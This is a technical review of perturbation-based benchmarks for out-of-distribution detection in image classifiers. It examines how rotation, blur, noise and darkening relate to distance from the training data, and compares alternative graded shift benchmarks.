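Rotating a square image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position, so no pixel value changes. At other angles the rotated pixels fall between grid positions, and the software has to estimate new values. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which slightly blurs the image. If neighbouring pixels varied independently, this blur would remove a little over half of their variance at a typical angle.

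Interpolation blurs an image about as much at 10 degrees of rotation as at 45, and not at all at 90. This alone would make confidence drop suddenly after 0 degrees, with a narrow spike at each multiple of 90, at least in a detector that responds correctly to blur.

Rotation also turns the corners of the image out of the frame and leaves empty triangles, which the software must fill, often with black. If the frame keeps its size, the empty share of the image at an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees is

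$$1 - \frac{2}{1 + \sin\theta + \cos\theta}$$

Rotating a square photograph within its frame leaves black triangles in the corners. They cover 7% of the frame at 10 degrees, 12% at 20 degrees and 17% at 45 degrees, but none of it at 90. Few training photographs have these triangles, so a photograph turned by 45 degrees may be less like the training data than one turned by 90, whatever the photograph shows.

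Both effects would put peaks at multiples of 90 degrees, where Xu-Darme and colleagues found them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But neither effect explains why the CIFAR-10 peaks came at 45 degrees, where the empty corners are largest. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, and both classifiers are eighteen-layer ResNets, so rotation should damage both sets of images equally. Black corners might raise the confidence of GradNorm and FNRD, since their confidence also rose as CIFAR-10 images darkened. But MSP had the same peaks, even though its confidence fell as the images darkened.

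The bird and car datasets shared an image size, a classifier architecture, training settings and a list of angles, so corners and interpolation alone can't account for the difference between −0.95 and −0.76. What the images show, and what the classifier learned from them, must matter too.

### Rotated digits

MNIST is a good test case because its digits are white on a black background with a black margin, so the black corners added by rotation are invisible. That leaves interpolation and the shapes of the digits as possible explanations. Neither a 90-degree nor a 180-degree rotation needs interpolation, but the reported peaks in confidence are at 180 degrees, so avoiding interpolation was not enough to produce a noticeable peak at 90.

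One simple explanation is that some digits still look like digits after a half turn. A 0, 1 or 8 looks much the same, while a 6 becomes a 9 and a 9 becomes a 6. Suppose a hypothetical detector gives these five classes an average confidence of 0.95 at 180 degrees and the other five 0.60, for an overall average of 0.775. At 90 degrees only the 0 still looks like a digit, so if it scores 0.95 and the other nine classes score 0.60, the average is about 0.635. Average confidence would then rise between 90 and 180 degrees even if the detector's score were reasonable for every image.

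The 6 that becomes a 9 is a special case because a reader would now call it a 9, although the dataset still labels it "6". It closely resembles the 9s in the training set, so high confidence is the right response, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) tested a small digit classifier on twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. The classifier used dropout, which switches off random units during training. They kept dropout on during the test, ran each image 100 times and used the spread of the outputs to measure the network's uncertainty. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images it classified as 5, the outputs varied enormously between runs, although the softmax value from a single run could be close to 1. They argue that a person should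 label such images.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) extended this illustration to a test on a whole dataset. The researchers rotated MNIST digits by increasing amounts and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty, from plain softmax to ensembles of ten networks. Accuracy fell for every method, as they expected, and they wanted uncertainty to rise as it fell. They explicitly assumed this loss of accuracy when they said how uncertainty should behave. The perturbation benchmark doesn't use labels, so it can't check whether a larger angle makes classification harder. They also found that the ranking of methods on MNIST didn't carry over to their other datasets, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from digits.

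*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (Soni, Shah and Moore, 2020) gives an example of confidence falling and then recovering as a single image is rotated. A slight rotation of a 1 lowered the top softmax probability from 99% to 74%. At 90 degrees it was 99% again, but for the class 7. The paper's method compares the image's Mahalanobis distances to the two most likely classes, and rated the same image as highly uncertain between 7 and 4.

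This failure differs from the case of the 6 and the 9. A 1 on its side is a horizontal bar, which few people would read as a 7, so the softmax score is wrong. The alternative score shows that the network's activations contained some evidence of the problem. Soni and colleagues conclude that their method detects uncertainty robustly as rotation increases, but one digit is weak evidence for that conclusion.

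Several researchers choose their angles or classes to limit such problems. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) rotates CIFAR-10 images through a full circle but uses a narrower range for house numbers, because even an ideal network shouldn't treat a digit the same at every angle. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) leaves the 9s out of its MNIST training images, presumably because they resemble upside-down 6s. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) rotates digits by 30 to 45 degrees so they won't look like the originals, but concedes that many still resemble training images. These choices are reasonable, but each relies on the researcher's judgement of which rotated digits look strange.

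### Symmetry, edges and flips in photographs

Parts of a photograph may look the same upside down, even though few whole photographs do. A wheel, for example, looks similar at any angle. The first paper's pattern detector ignores where in the image a filter responds, so a filter that responds to wheels could do so as strongly when they are at the top as when they are at the bottom. This might explain the peak for upside-down cars. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe the effect as invariance to horizontal symmetry, but they didn't test which patterns caused it.

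Straight edges may also explain why confidence doesn't fall steadily. Many photographs contain horizontal and vertical lines, such as horizons and walls, and a quarter turn exchanges the two. *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) describes networks trained to score how far a photograph is from upright, tested on 600 photographs at 36 angles each. One version correctly gave upright photographs the lowest median score, but its scores also dipped at 90 and 180 degrees in a way that could cause mistakes. If a network trained to detect rotation has more trouble at these angles, it isn't surprising that a network trained on object classes does too. Interpolation could also have contributed to the dips, since rotating an image by these angles doesn't require any.

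Saranchuk and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Effect of Rotation Angle in Self-Supervised Pre-training is Dataset-Dependent*, tested an explanation based on edges, though without measuring confidence. They trained networks on three sets of medical images and measured how well the regions that influenced each network overlapped with the regions that experts had marked. They did this for 75 images per dataset at every degree of rotation, and cropped the borders to keep the networks from relying on artefacts there. The overlap rose and fell every 90 degrees in all three datasets, but the peaks were in different places:

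| Images | Angles of the peaks | Range of the overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 90°, 180°, 270° | 0.627 to 0.658 |
| Lung X-rays | 66°, 156°, 246°, 336° | 0.470 to 0.476 |
| Images of the digestive tract | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | 0.346 to 0.360 |

Saranchuk and Guerzhoy suspected that networks were using edge directions as a shortcut for recognising certain rotations. Tests with a separate classifier that used only edge directions did not support this, and they call the results inconclusive. The differences in overlap are also small. Still, the experiment is a precedent for the contrast between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the same procedure produced peaks at 45 degrees on one dataset and at 90 degrees on another.

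Training can also make some rotations familiar. If a classifier is trained on images turned by 90 degrees, those images are no longer OOD, and high confidence is correct. Flips are more common in training than rotations. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, trained their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with random left-right flips. A half turn is the same as a left-right flip followed by a top-bottom flip, so a classifier that ignores left-right flips should treat a half turn as a top-bottom flip. This helps explain high confidence at 180 degrees for objects whose top and bottom halves mirror each other, but not peaks at 45 or 90 degrees. Flips are also an unlikely cause of the peak on cars, because Xu-Darme and colleagues altered that classifier's training images only by random cropping.

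### A control for corners and interpolation

A tester could remove the effect of corners by masking everything outside the largest circle that fits inside each image, at every angle including zero. The circle keeps 79% of the image, and its outline doesn't change when it turns. Masked images are themselves unusual, so the tester should compare each masked, rotated image with the masked upright one. Training the classifier on masked images would be better still.

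Interpolation needs a second step, because images at 0 or 90 degrees would otherwise stay sharper than the rest. One solution is to test angles in steps of 15 degrees and reach each one in two turns, first 7.5 degrees and then the remainder. For the upright version, the tester turns the image 7.5 degrees forward and 7.5 degrees back. Neither turn is a multiple of 90 degrees, so every version is interpolated twice and blurred by roughly the same amount. For datasets with large originals, such as ImageNet, the tester could instead rotate the full-size photograph and then shrink it, which makes the blur negligible.

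Peaks that survived both steps would have to come from the contents of the images or from training. Further tests could separate these causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric objects | plot each class separately | peaks in symmetric classes, with correct predictions |
| One class resembling another | record the predicted class at each angle | peaks where predictions switch to the look-alike class |
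| Flips or rotations in training | retrain without them | smaller peaks |

In their second paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues do not say which interpolation method they used or how they filled the corners, so even the size of the geometric effect is hard to estimate from their results.

### Is the detector wrong, or the angle?

For digits, the reason depends on the image. An upside-down 8 is closer to the training data than a sideways 8, so a detector is right to give it more confidence, and the angle is a poor measure of distance from the training data. A sideways 1 is far from any training digit, so the detector is wrong to give it a softmax score of 99%.

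For photographs, classification accuracy at each angle would help to explain the pattern. If accuracy peaked at 90 degrees along with confidence, the classifier would be recognising more objects there, as the suggestion of invariance implies. If only confidence peaked, the detector would be falsely reassuring. Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, measured both on rotated images but published only averages over 36 angles from 0 to 350 degrees. An eighteen-layer ResNet classified 43% of rotated CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 95% of upright ones, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 42 percentage points. The classifier was clearly far too confident and not invariant to rotation in general, but these averages can't show whether it was more accurate at a few angles.

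Confidence can also be highest at the wrong angle for an individual image. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) straightens digits by trying several rotations and keeping the one with the highest confidence. This greatly improved accuracy on heavily rotated digits but reduced it on upright ones, because a tilted version sometimes had higher confidence than the upright one. The paper recommends changing the angle only when the gain in confidence is large.

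On balance, the low rotation scores are weaker evidence about the detectors than the noise scores, because a half turn returns some digits to the training distribution, while adding noise should not make an image cleaner. Restricting the test to angles below 45 degrees would avoid most of these cases, but it would make the black corners a bigger problem. Their area grows steadily from 0 to 45 degrees, so a detector that responded only to them and ignored the object could get a perfect score.

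## Does the size of a perturbation measure distance from the training data?

The size of a perturbation measures how much a tester has changed an image from its original. It measures distance from the training data only indirectly, because the training data contain thousands of other images. A perturbation can move an image away from its original and closer to other training images. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it look like a 9.

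In the benchmark, larger settings probably take noisy and dark images further from the training data over most of the range. Stronger blur increases the distance only up to a certain setting, and larger rotations don't reliably increase it. None of the settings measures distance in a unit that can be compared across perturbations.

### Blur stops changing while its setting grows

The benchmark's 3 by 3 blur is equivalent to taking a weighted average of three neighbouring pixels along each row and then along each column. For a standard deviation $\sigma$, the centre pixel has a weight of

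$$w_0 = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

and its two neighbours share the rest equally.

How much the blur changes an image depends on the width of the image's details. If an image consists of smooth vertical stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels, the blur multiplies their contrast by $w_0 + (1 - w_0)\cos(2\pi/p)$. The table gives the result for very fine and wider stripes.

| Standard deviation | Centre weight | Contrast left, stripes repeating every 2 pixels | Contrast left, stripes repeating every 8 pixels |
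|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.34 | −0.32 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.81 |

The small kernel makes the last three levels nearly identical, so the wider stripes keep 81% of their contrast at each. The finest stripes disappear at a standard deviation of about 0.85, then return with light and dark swapped (shown by the minus signs). At the strongest setting they have a third of their original contrast, so for this one kind of detail, a stronger setting brings back part of the pattern.

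Large photographs contain little detail this fine, so the effect matters more for small images. Xu-Darme and colleagues also ran the test on CIFAR-100 images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels. If they applied the blur after enlarging them, the kernel covered less than half the width of one original pixel, so even the strongest blur would have barely changed the images.

The fixed kernel size causes this problem and would be easy to correct. If the kernel grew with the standard deviation, a standard deviation of 2 would leave the wider stripes with 29% of their contrast, and a standard deviation of 10 would leave them with almost none.

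### Noise and the limits of a pixel

The case for ordering images by perturbation size is strongest for noise. Adding Gaussian noise at a ratio of 0.3 and then independent noise at 0.4 has the same effect as adding it once at 0.5, because variances add and 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. An image at 0.5 is therefore equivalent to an image at 0.3 with more noise added, and the extra noise cannot recover what the first noise hid. This argument concerns only the distance from the original image. But few training photographs look like television static, so a very noisy image is almost certainly far from the training data as well.

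The amounts are less reliable than the order, because image software usually clips pixel values to a fixed range. If that range is 0 to 1, a pixel that noise raises to 1.4 becomes 1, and one lowered to −0.2 becomes 0. The table shows the effect for an image that uses the full range.

| Noise ratio | Standard deviation of a mid-grey pixel, no clipping | Standard deviation of a mid-grey pixel, clipped | Average value of a black pixel, clipped |
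|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

With clipping, the mid-grey pixel's standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.36 over the first half of the scale, and by only another 0.07 over the second half. At a ratio of 1.0, 62% of mid-grey pixels become pure black or pure white.

Clipping also reduces contrast, because noise can then only brighten black pixels and darken white ones. At a ratio of 1.0, black pixels average 0.32 and white ones average 0.68. The strongest noise levels therefore both add noise and reduce contrast, and a detector may respond to either change.

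Neither of the 2023 papers mentions clipping, although it affects how to interpret a rise in confidence. Without clipping, pixel values go beyond those of any real image, so the proof by Hein and colleagues that confidence approaches 1 for ever larger inputs becomes more relevant. Clipping keeps the inputs within the normal range, so a rise in confidence needs another explanation.

### Darkening an image that was too bright

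Brightness is the clearest example of a perturbation that can bring an image closer to the training data while moving it further from the original image. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, point out that the same amount of brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright image and easier to see in a dark one. Darkening has the opposite effects.

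Suppose that the average brightness of training images is 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between images. The table gives the distance of three photographs from that average, in standard deviations, as the benchmark darkens them. (All these values are invented.)

| Photograph | Original brightness | Distance at setting 1.0 | Distance at setting 0.6 | Distance at setting 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
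| Beach at noon | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Typical photograph | 0.45 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Street at night | 0.15 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Darkening the beach photograph makes it much more typical before making it too dark, so a detector would be correct to grow more confident about it at 0.6.

Averaged over a whole test set, darkening reduces the distance from the training data only at the weakest setting. If brightness follows a bell curve with the same average and spread, the average distance falls from 0.80 without darkening to 0.76 at a setting of 0.9, then rises steadily, from 0.81 at 0.8 to 2.70 at 0.1. A detector that tracked this distance perfectly would put the two weakest of the eight levels in the wrong order, giving a correlation of 0.98 instead of 1.

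MSP's published score on the varied objects of Caltech-101 is 0.98. With eight levels, this means that exactly one pair of neighbouring levels is out of order. Xu-Darme and colleagues don't give the averages, so the pair could be anywhere on the scale, but the example shows why a score just below 1 isn't necessarily a fault in the detector.

The network's input also depends on how the software prepares the image. Most pipelines normalise each colour channel by subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. For the red channel of ImageNet photographs, the usual values are 0.485 and 0.229, so pixel values from 0 to 1 become inputs from −2.12 to 2.25. At a brightness of 0.1, the inputs run only from −2.12 to −1.68. This darkening shrinks the contrast to a tenth and moves the whole image to the bottom of the input range.

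Some pipelines instead normalise each image with its own average and standard deviation. Darkening then has almost no effect, because both values shrink by the same factor as the pixels. Only rounding error remains, since an image stored with 256 levels per channel has about 26 left at a brightness of 0.1. The same brightness setting can therefore be a large shift for one classifier and almost none for another. The 2023 papers don't describe their normalisation.

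### A noise ratio and an angle share no unit

A noise ratio of 0.3 is a fraction of an image's range of pixel values, whereas a rotation of 30 degrees is an angle. There is no fixed conversion between the two, because the effect of each depends on the image. In a photograph of clear blue sky with a single bird, the noise would affect the whole image, while the rotation would change few pixels apart from the bird and the corners. In a photograph of a brick wall, the same rotation would change most of the pixels, but the wall would still be easy to recognize.

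A tester could compare two kinds of perturbation by how much each changes the pixels. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is −10 times the base-10 logarithm of the average squared change. A lower PSNR means more damage. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) calibrates six simulated camera-sensor faults this way, each with five severity levels. Before testing any model, the researchers measured PSNR and structural similarity, which compares local patterns, on 500 images per dataset. They required the damage to increase at every level, from a PSNR near 25 at level 1 to between 12 and 14 at level 5.

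Even so, sensor faults at level 5 were often harsher than the other kinds of damage at that level. The paper concludes that levels are comparable within one kind of damage, but that the same level doesn't mean equal difficulty across kinds.

The benchmark's noise is severe by this measure. A noise ratio of 0.2 on a full-range image gives a PSNR of 14 before clipping, about as bad as level 5 in that study. Six of the eight noise levels in the first paper by Xu-Darme and colleagues are at least that strong. Most of the noise score therefore depends on how a detector ranks badly damaged images against even more damaged ones.

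Measures designed to match human judgement have similar problems. Shen and colleagues used visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of an image's visible information survives a perturbation. They defined visual change as one minus that value, with a floor of zero. They applied each perturbation at random strengths, then grouped the resulting images by visual change instead of by setting. This solves the problem of bright and dark photographs, since each altered image gets its own measurement, but the measure doesn't handle geometric changes such as rotation.

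In tests with 7,718 people, different types of noise affected human accuracy in similar ways, while their effects on neural networks varied by noise type. Two images that a scale correctly rates as equally damaged for a person may therefore not be equally damaged for a network.

The choice of measure also changes the result. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) compares three measures on ImageNet-C by converting each kind of damage into an equivalent amount of Gaussian noise. LPIPS, a widely used measure based on the activations of a trained network, was less sensitive to fog than the other two. MS-SSIM, an extended form of structural similarity, was more sensitive to zoom. The comparison was partly subjective and the paper calls it inconclusive, but it suggests there is no single way to convert fog or zoom into an equivalent amount of noise.

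The benchmark's rank correlation avoids this problem because it uses only order. The Mohs scale of hardness does the same. It ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and diamond at 10 is several times harder than corundum at 9. Order supports fewer conclusions than distance does. Correlations of −1.0 for noise and −0.5 for rotation don't mean that a detector is twice as sensitive to noise, and no correlation can show that a blurred dataset is closer to the training data than a rotated one.

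In their second paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues write that the benchmark aims to provide "a quantifiable distance between ID and OoD datasets". The perturbation settings are quantifiable, but the method doesn't convert them into a distance. The benchmark requires only their weaker assumption that the discrepancy correlates with the setting.

### The case for using the setting anyway

The strongest argument for using a perturbation's size to measure distance is that the tester knows the size exactly. A 30-degree rotation is the same for every detector and classifier, and anyone can reproduce it. This measure also needs no extra networks, whereas Xu-Darme and colleagues object that an earlier alternative requires training several.

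Perturbation size has the advantage of not depending on the detector, whose own score can separate OOD images from ID images well and still be a poor measure of how far an image is from the training data. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several detectors, including energy and the Mahalanobis distance, separated CIFAR-10, the ID data, from each of several OOD datasets with a high AUROC. But their scores for the different OOD datasets overlapped heavily, and neither a clustering algorithm nor a small trained network could reliably tell from the scores which dataset an image came from.

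The three alternatives below, including measures of how much whole datasets differ, cover changes that a blur or rotation can't produce. But each depends on other trained networks, which can also make mistakes on unfamiliar images.

### Generating a shifted dataset

The alternative that Xu-Darme and colleagues had in mind comes from Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They distinguish how similar two images look from how similar their subjects are. They call a dataset "shifted" if it looks different from the training data but shows the same classes, and "near OOD" if it looks similar but shows different classes.

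They generate both kinds with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. For the shifted images, the generator starts from a real photograph and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} - \lambda_p \,\text{LPIPS} + \lambda_s \,\text{MI}$$

The first term is the usual loss for making convincing images. The second rewards a large LPIPS difference from the original photograph. The third penalises mutual information (MI), a measure of disagreement within a group of classifiers, on the assumption that the classifiers will agree about familiar classes. For example, with two classifiers and two classes, MI is zero if both classifiers give a class a probability of 0.9, and 0.37 if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. For near-OOD images, the generator starts from random numbers and the signs of the last two terms change, so it makes images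 that look familiar but on which the classifiers disagree.

The method produces one shifted set without graded steps, so it can't directly replace the perturbation scales. Mukhoti and colleagues used their shifted images to test whether classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy, and tested OOD detectors only on the near-OOD images. The near-OOD images were harder to detect than most standard OOD datasets. Models that did well on them broadly did well on the standard datasets too, which supports using them to test detectors.

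In one check, they scaled the different kinds of ImageNet-C damage so that each altered image was a Euclidean distance of 50 from the original in pixel values. The average LPIPS distance still differed between kinds of damage, so equal changes to the pixels didn't produce equal changes in the network's features.

The generator was trained to maximise LPIPS, so the high LPIPS of its shifted images is weak evidence of a large shift. FID, which measures the difference between two sets of images, is a fairer check because it was not used in training. On CIFAR-10, the shifted set had a higher FID than most, but not all, types of corruption at the strongest level of CIFAR-10-C. The method therefore produced a substantial visual shift, though its size depends on which network is used to measure it.

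### Sorting real images by their distance in CLIP

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use existing photographs. They compare deciding what counts as OOD to the sorites paradox, in which nobody can say how many grains one must remove before a heap of sand stops being a heap. They therefore measure the amount of shift and leave the boundary undecided. Their benchmark, Incremental Shift OOD, sorts 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, by distance from the standard thousand-class set.

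Long and colleagues measure distance in CLIP's shared feature space for images and text. They learn a rotation of this space that puts information about the subject in one half of the feature vector and information about style and image quality in the other. They learn it from text alone, because it is easy to change only the style of "a photo of a dog" ("a sketch of a dog") or only the subject ("a photo of a car"). They then apply the rotation to images, measure each half's distance to the tenth-nearest image in the in-distribution set, and divide each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 combinations of semantic and covariate shift.

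They report how each detector's AUROC changes from level to level. They also generated a second set of images in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass, because ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles.

| Detector | AUROC points gained per semantic level, real images | Correlation of AUROC with covariate level, real images | Correlation of AUROC with covariate level, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
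| MSP | 5.6 | −0.96 | 0.36 |
| KNN | 6.6 | −0.93 | 0.92 |
| MDS | 3.5 | −0.91 | 0.99 |
| GradNorm | 1.3 | −0.49 | −0.85 |

A greater semantic shift made images easier to detect for nearly every method, as expected if the scale worked. The results for covariate shift are less clear, because the sign reverses for three of these four detectors. Long and colleagues suggest that moderate style changes make it harder for the networks to recognise the subject, whereas extreme styles look OOD in themselves.

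That is plausible, but the two sets were also graded differently, the real images by their CLIP image features and the generated ones by the CLIP text features of their prompts. A covariate level of 5 may not mean the same amount of shift in both, so the two columns may not be parts of one curve.

Long and colleagues' own checks give reasons to doubt that CLIP is the fair "referee" they describe. They argue that its training data were broad enough to cover everything in the benchmark, but CLIP classified 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and only 44% of the damaged ones in ImageNet-C. It is therefore less reliable on the blurred and noisy images that the perturbation benchmark uses. The split into two halves is also incomplete, because the half meant to hold only style still identified the right class 7% of the time, about seventy times the rate of random guessing among a thousand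 classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also relied on CLIP to group datasets into near, mid and far, so agreement between the two benchmarks wouldn't be independent confirmation.

### Adding snow with a slider

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, keep an adjustable setting like that of Xu-Darme and colleagues but apply it to more realistic changes. They use Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and train small additions to its weights that act as sliders. If $\theta$ stands for the model's original weights, the altered weights are

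$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{slider}}$$

where the scale $s$ controls the strength of the effect. At zero the model might generate an ordinary picture of a fox, and as $s$ grows the same scene fills with snow. There are fourteen shifts, eight of them styles such as cartoon or tattoo and six of them conditions such as fog or dust. Each shift has a separate slider for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The sliders are active only for the last 75% of the generation steps, which keeps the layout of the scene similar.

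Because the scale is continuous, Dünkel and colleagues can record a failure point for each image, the smallest value of $s$ at which a classifier gives the wrong label. They tested more than 40 classifiers but no OOD detectors. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but many of the failures on cartoon images came suddenly at a scale of about 1.5. The ranking of the classifiers could also change along a scale. For paintings, one standard vision transformer did better than the others at low settings and worse at high ones, which a single average would not show.

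Failure points are easier to interpret than correlations because they give the setting at which the classifier first goes wrong. But like any measure based on a first crossing, they ignore later recovery. A classifier that failed at 1.5 and was right again at 2.0 would have the same failure point as one that failed at 1.5 and never recovered. Failure points also require correct labels, which the perturbation benchmark doesn't need.

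On average, images made at a higher slider scale do show a stronger shift. People could clearly identify the intended shift in 24% of images at a scale of 1.0, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5. But when Dünkel and colleagues raised the slider by one step of 0.5, the image became a better match for the description of the shift, as measured by CLIP, in only 73% of cases. The order is reliable enough for averages over thousands of images, but it would be risky to rely on it for a single image.

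A high slider setting can also make the object unrecognizable. In a trial with snow and cartoon images, people judged that only 2,110 of the 2,966 images at the highest setting still belonged to their class. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filter the benchmark with CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. After filtering, people found only three out-of-class images in a sample of 300. But the selection of difficult images depends partly on these two networks, as well as on the one that generated the images. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in CLIP's training data may affect the results and that classifiers may react to the images being synthetic.

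### Distance for which classifier?

All these scales grade an image without regard to the classifier under test. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, a later paper by Long and colleagues, gives a reason why grading images fairly this way may be impossible. It proves that when the classes form equally spread, bell-shaped clusters, a trained linear classifier responds only to directions in which the class averages differ.

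Suppose two classes have averages at (0, 0) and (4, 0). They differ only in the first coordinate, so the trained classifier ignores the second. An image that moves from (0, 0) to (0, 100) is extremely far from the training data by any ordinary measure, but its logits don't change. Detecting the move therefore requires a detector that uses more than the logits, such as one that measures distance in both coordinates.

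The proof for more general networks assumes that the training loss approaches zero and that the input variables are independent, which pixels are not. Real networks are also less selective, since the benchmark's classifiers responded to noise and darkness. Still, the argument explains why the same perturbation setting can be a different amount of shift for different classifiers. Many of the 200 bird species in CUB-200 differ in fine details of plumage, so blurring removes details that a species classifier needs. The same blur would hardly affect a classifier that only had to tell birds from trucks.

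## Do other graded tests show the same pattern?

Other graded tests mostly agree with the 2023 benchmark. Scores usually move in the expected direction as damage to an image grows, and the exceptions depend on the kind of damage, the network and the scoring method. But the tests differ in what they compare, and some that look similar measure something different.

### The same four perturbations, measured as dissimilarity

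The study most similar to the benchmark is *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Model Performance via Anomaly-Based Dataset Dissimilarity Measures*, published in 2024 by Incorvaia, Hond and Asgari. It isn't fully independent, because Incorvaia and Hond also co-authored the first 2023 paper. The three researchers rotated, blurred, added noise to and changed the brightness of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then calculated how dissimilar the altered dataset was from the original, rather than averaging a detector's confidence, so a good measure should rise with the size of the perturbation.

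Their calculation passes each image through a network and records the activations of a fixed set of neurons. Principal component analysis compresses these into fewer, uncorrelated numbers. The histogram-based outlier score then builds a histogram of each number over the reference images and adds up how rare an image's values are. For example, if an image's two values fall in bars that hold 50% and 10% of the reference images, its score in base-10 logarithms is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. If both values fall in bars that hold 1%, the score is 4. The calculation then combines the scores of all the images into one dissimilarity value for the dataset.

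Incorvaia and colleagues tested four versions of the measure, PM0 to PM3. They used two versions of LeNet-5, a small early network for reading digits, one with tanh activation and one with ReLU. They also used an eighteen-layer ResNet. Each cell gives the Spearman correlations for the two LeNet-5 networks, then for the ResNet where they tested it.

| Measure | Rotation | Blur | Noise | Brightness |
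|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM0 | 1.00, 0.83 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.32, 1.00 |
| PM1 | −0.03, −0.60 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.66 | −0.06, 1.00 |
| PM2 | 1.00, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.83, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.94, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| PM3 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.94 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.94 | 0.94, 1.00, 1.00 |

Of the 40 correlations, 32 are above 0.8, and PM1 accounts for six of the other eight. PM1 probably fails on rotation because the measure itself is flawed. With the LeNet-5 network where PM1 scored −0.03, the other three measures scored 1.00 on the same rotated images. If rotation had brought the images closer to the originals in every sense, all four measures should have scored low.

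The correlations for rotation, blur and noise are all values that six levels can produce, so those tests probably used six levels. With six levels, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.94, and a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the conventional 5% level. PM3's correlation of 0.66 on rotation is therefore weak evidence of any trend.

Rotation causes much less trouble here than in the 2023 benchmark, where the correlation between confidence and angle averaged only −0.31 on CIFAR-10. A small number of levels or a smaller range of angles could explain part of the difference. For example, six evenly spaced angles from 0 to 180 degrees would include 36 and 72 but miss a narrow peak at 45. It is therefore too early to conclude that dissimilarity measures handle rotation better than detectors do.

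Incorvaia and colleagues built these measures to predict how well a classifier would perform on new data, but a measure can rank perturbations correctly and still estimate poorly how much they reduce performance. With the ResNet, PM2 and PM3 ranked the perturbations almost perfectly, yet their typical errors in predicted performance were 0.127 and 0.099. With the LeNet-5 networks, where the ranking was less reliable, the errors were only 0.049 to 0.071. This comparison is rough because the tasks may not have been equally hard.

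### Fifteen kinds of damage at five severities

In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) report one of the most detailed severity tests. They tested a single CIFAR-10 classifier, a 56-layer ResNet, on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. For each condition, they calculated AUROC by comparing 5,000 clean images with 5,000 damaged ones, and repeated this with ten random selections of images.

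The table shows nine of the fifteen kinds of damage. The score is the second-largest softmax probability, which is high when the classifier splits most of its probability between two classes. The score's average AUROC over all 75 conditions is 68.6, the same as for MSP.

| Damage | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 53.5 | 57.7 | 1.00 |
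| Fog | 49.9 | 52.1 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 1.00 |
| Contrast | 50.6 | 56.6 | 62.2 | 70.7 | 89.4 | 1.00 |
| Defocus blur | 50.3 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 69.9 | 80.9 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 69.3 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 1.00 |
| Impulse noise | 63.2 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 1.00 |
| Motion blur | 59.3 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 58.5 | 68.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 71.5 | 0.70 |
| Glass blur | 81.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 0.50 |

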